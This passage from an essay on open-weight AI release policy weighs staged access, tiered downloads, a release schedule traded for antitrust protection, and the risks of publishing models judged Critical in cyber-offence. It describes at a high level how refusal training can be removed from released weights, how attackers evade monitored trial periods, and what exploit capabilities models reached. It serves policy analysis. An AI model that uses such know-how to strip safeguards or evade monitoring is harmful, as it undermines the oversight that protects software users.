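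Amodei doesn't specify in his statement what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it. He thinks a ban would have some effect because people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. That is plausible for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters and needs a server, but much less so for a model that fits on one graphics card, or for anyone who already has a copy. Both men conclude that effective control would require China's cooperation, which they think is possible where the countries clearly share an interest.

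Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if tests slowed its open competitors, and Nvidia gains from every new model that needs chips. These interests don't make either company's position wrong, but they are a reason to check both companies' claims about risk against test results.

### Widening access in steps

Thinking Machines proposes that developers choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Trusted defenders would get early access to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and vetted researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would use a monitored service before anyone could download the weights, and a developer could stop at any stage.

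Hosted fine-tuning is the most interesting step, because customers can adapt the model while the provider can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step. Tinker would suit a company that wants a model adapted to its own data, but not a company that has to keep that data in house, as Hugging Face had to in July.

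The proposal is weakest at the final step, when the company publishes the weights. Attackers who know that publication is coming soon have good reason to behave well or stay away during the monitored period, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence of what will happen later. Thinking Machines admits it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready, so a developer can call almost any delay a staged release.

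#### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai briefly staged access to GLM-5.3 in August, holding back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use it during that time, in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws.

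Z.ai published the weights on schedule, on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Interconnects' list gives a date one week later. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. An attacker would ignore the licence, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

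Two weeks is enough time to run more tests and warn some software maintainers, but very little for those maintainers to fix hundreds of flaws and for their users to install the fixes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. According to *Media Monitor*, an Anthropic report published in late September called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

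GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by 22.2 points on ExploitBench, nearly three times Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, and closed almost half of the remaining gap to Fable 5. The case for a longer period of staged access was stronger for GLM-5.3 than for any other open release of 2026.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from later training, which more than doubled the ExploitBench score. This casts doubt on relying on OpenAI's gpt-oss study, in which extra cyber training barely raised the model's score. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but another company could do the same to any strong open model, and a pre-release test with a small training budget would not reveal how much the model could improve. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, although Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on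 cyber tasks.

#### Approved downloads

*Beyond the Binary* sets out a tiered scheme in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a defined risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, much as medical researchers apply for UK Biobank data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without holding the weights. Some future models might not qualify for any open tier.

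The approved downloads are a weak point because a single leak has the same effect as publication. If each of 500 institutions had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 92%. With 20 institutions it would be about 10%. Sandboxes avoid this problem and suit most research, so a developer should reserve downloads for a small group that needs them. Neither tier helps refused users much, because they seldom have scientific credentials. The scheme also needs agreed thresholds, which the report recommends that national AI safety institutes develop.

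#### A schedule in exchange for legal protection

Staging usually delays releases, but the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October, proposes a way to make them more regular. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. Under the proposal, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

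This addresses a problem that safeguards cannot fix. The institute thinks many developers choose Chinese models because American releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. The decline of Llama and the lack of a general successor to gpt-oss fit that explanation.

But an evaluation is useful only if some models can fail it, and frequent failures would make the release schedule unpredictable. Evaluators would also be under pressure to approve a promised release that companies were waiting for. The laboratory could promise a date but not a particular model, and publish a weaker model if the strongest candidate failed. The weaker model might attract few users, but that would be acceptable if it kept the evaluation able to reject models.

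### Models at the Critical level

A developer could not defend publishing a model like GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI defended gpt-oss, by showing that it stays below the High threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
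- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the same software. Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about. In other tests, Astra took over a computer through a web page opened in a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

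OpenAI still released Astra as a closed model because it considered the safeguards sufficient. Releasing the weights would remove most of those safeguards, including the classifiers, the stricter treatment of risky accounts and the monitoring that can stop an unauthorised action. The trained refusals would remain, and they have improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But somebody would publish a copy with the refusals removed, probably within weeks.

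Releasing an open model as strong as Astra could therefore be justified only if it added little, which would require other open models to have already caught up. If the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured in July held, open models would reach Astra's September level roughly between January and April 2027. They were still well behind in August, when GLM-5.3 scored 54.4.

Even after open models catch up, a developer would need to be more careful than OpenAI was with gpt-oss, because a cheaper or smaller model could give many more attackers a far more dangerous ability. As capability rises, the harm a release could cause would grow faster than the harm it avoids by diverting users, since better refusals would mostly affect less dangerous users.

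A developer in that position could still release a weaker model, as Meta did when it kept Muse Wonder closed, or remove the dangerous skill from training before release, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could also keep the strongest model on a monitored service while defenders use it to repair important software, and then test again. A model with comparable abilities in biology would require a much longer wait, because vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare.
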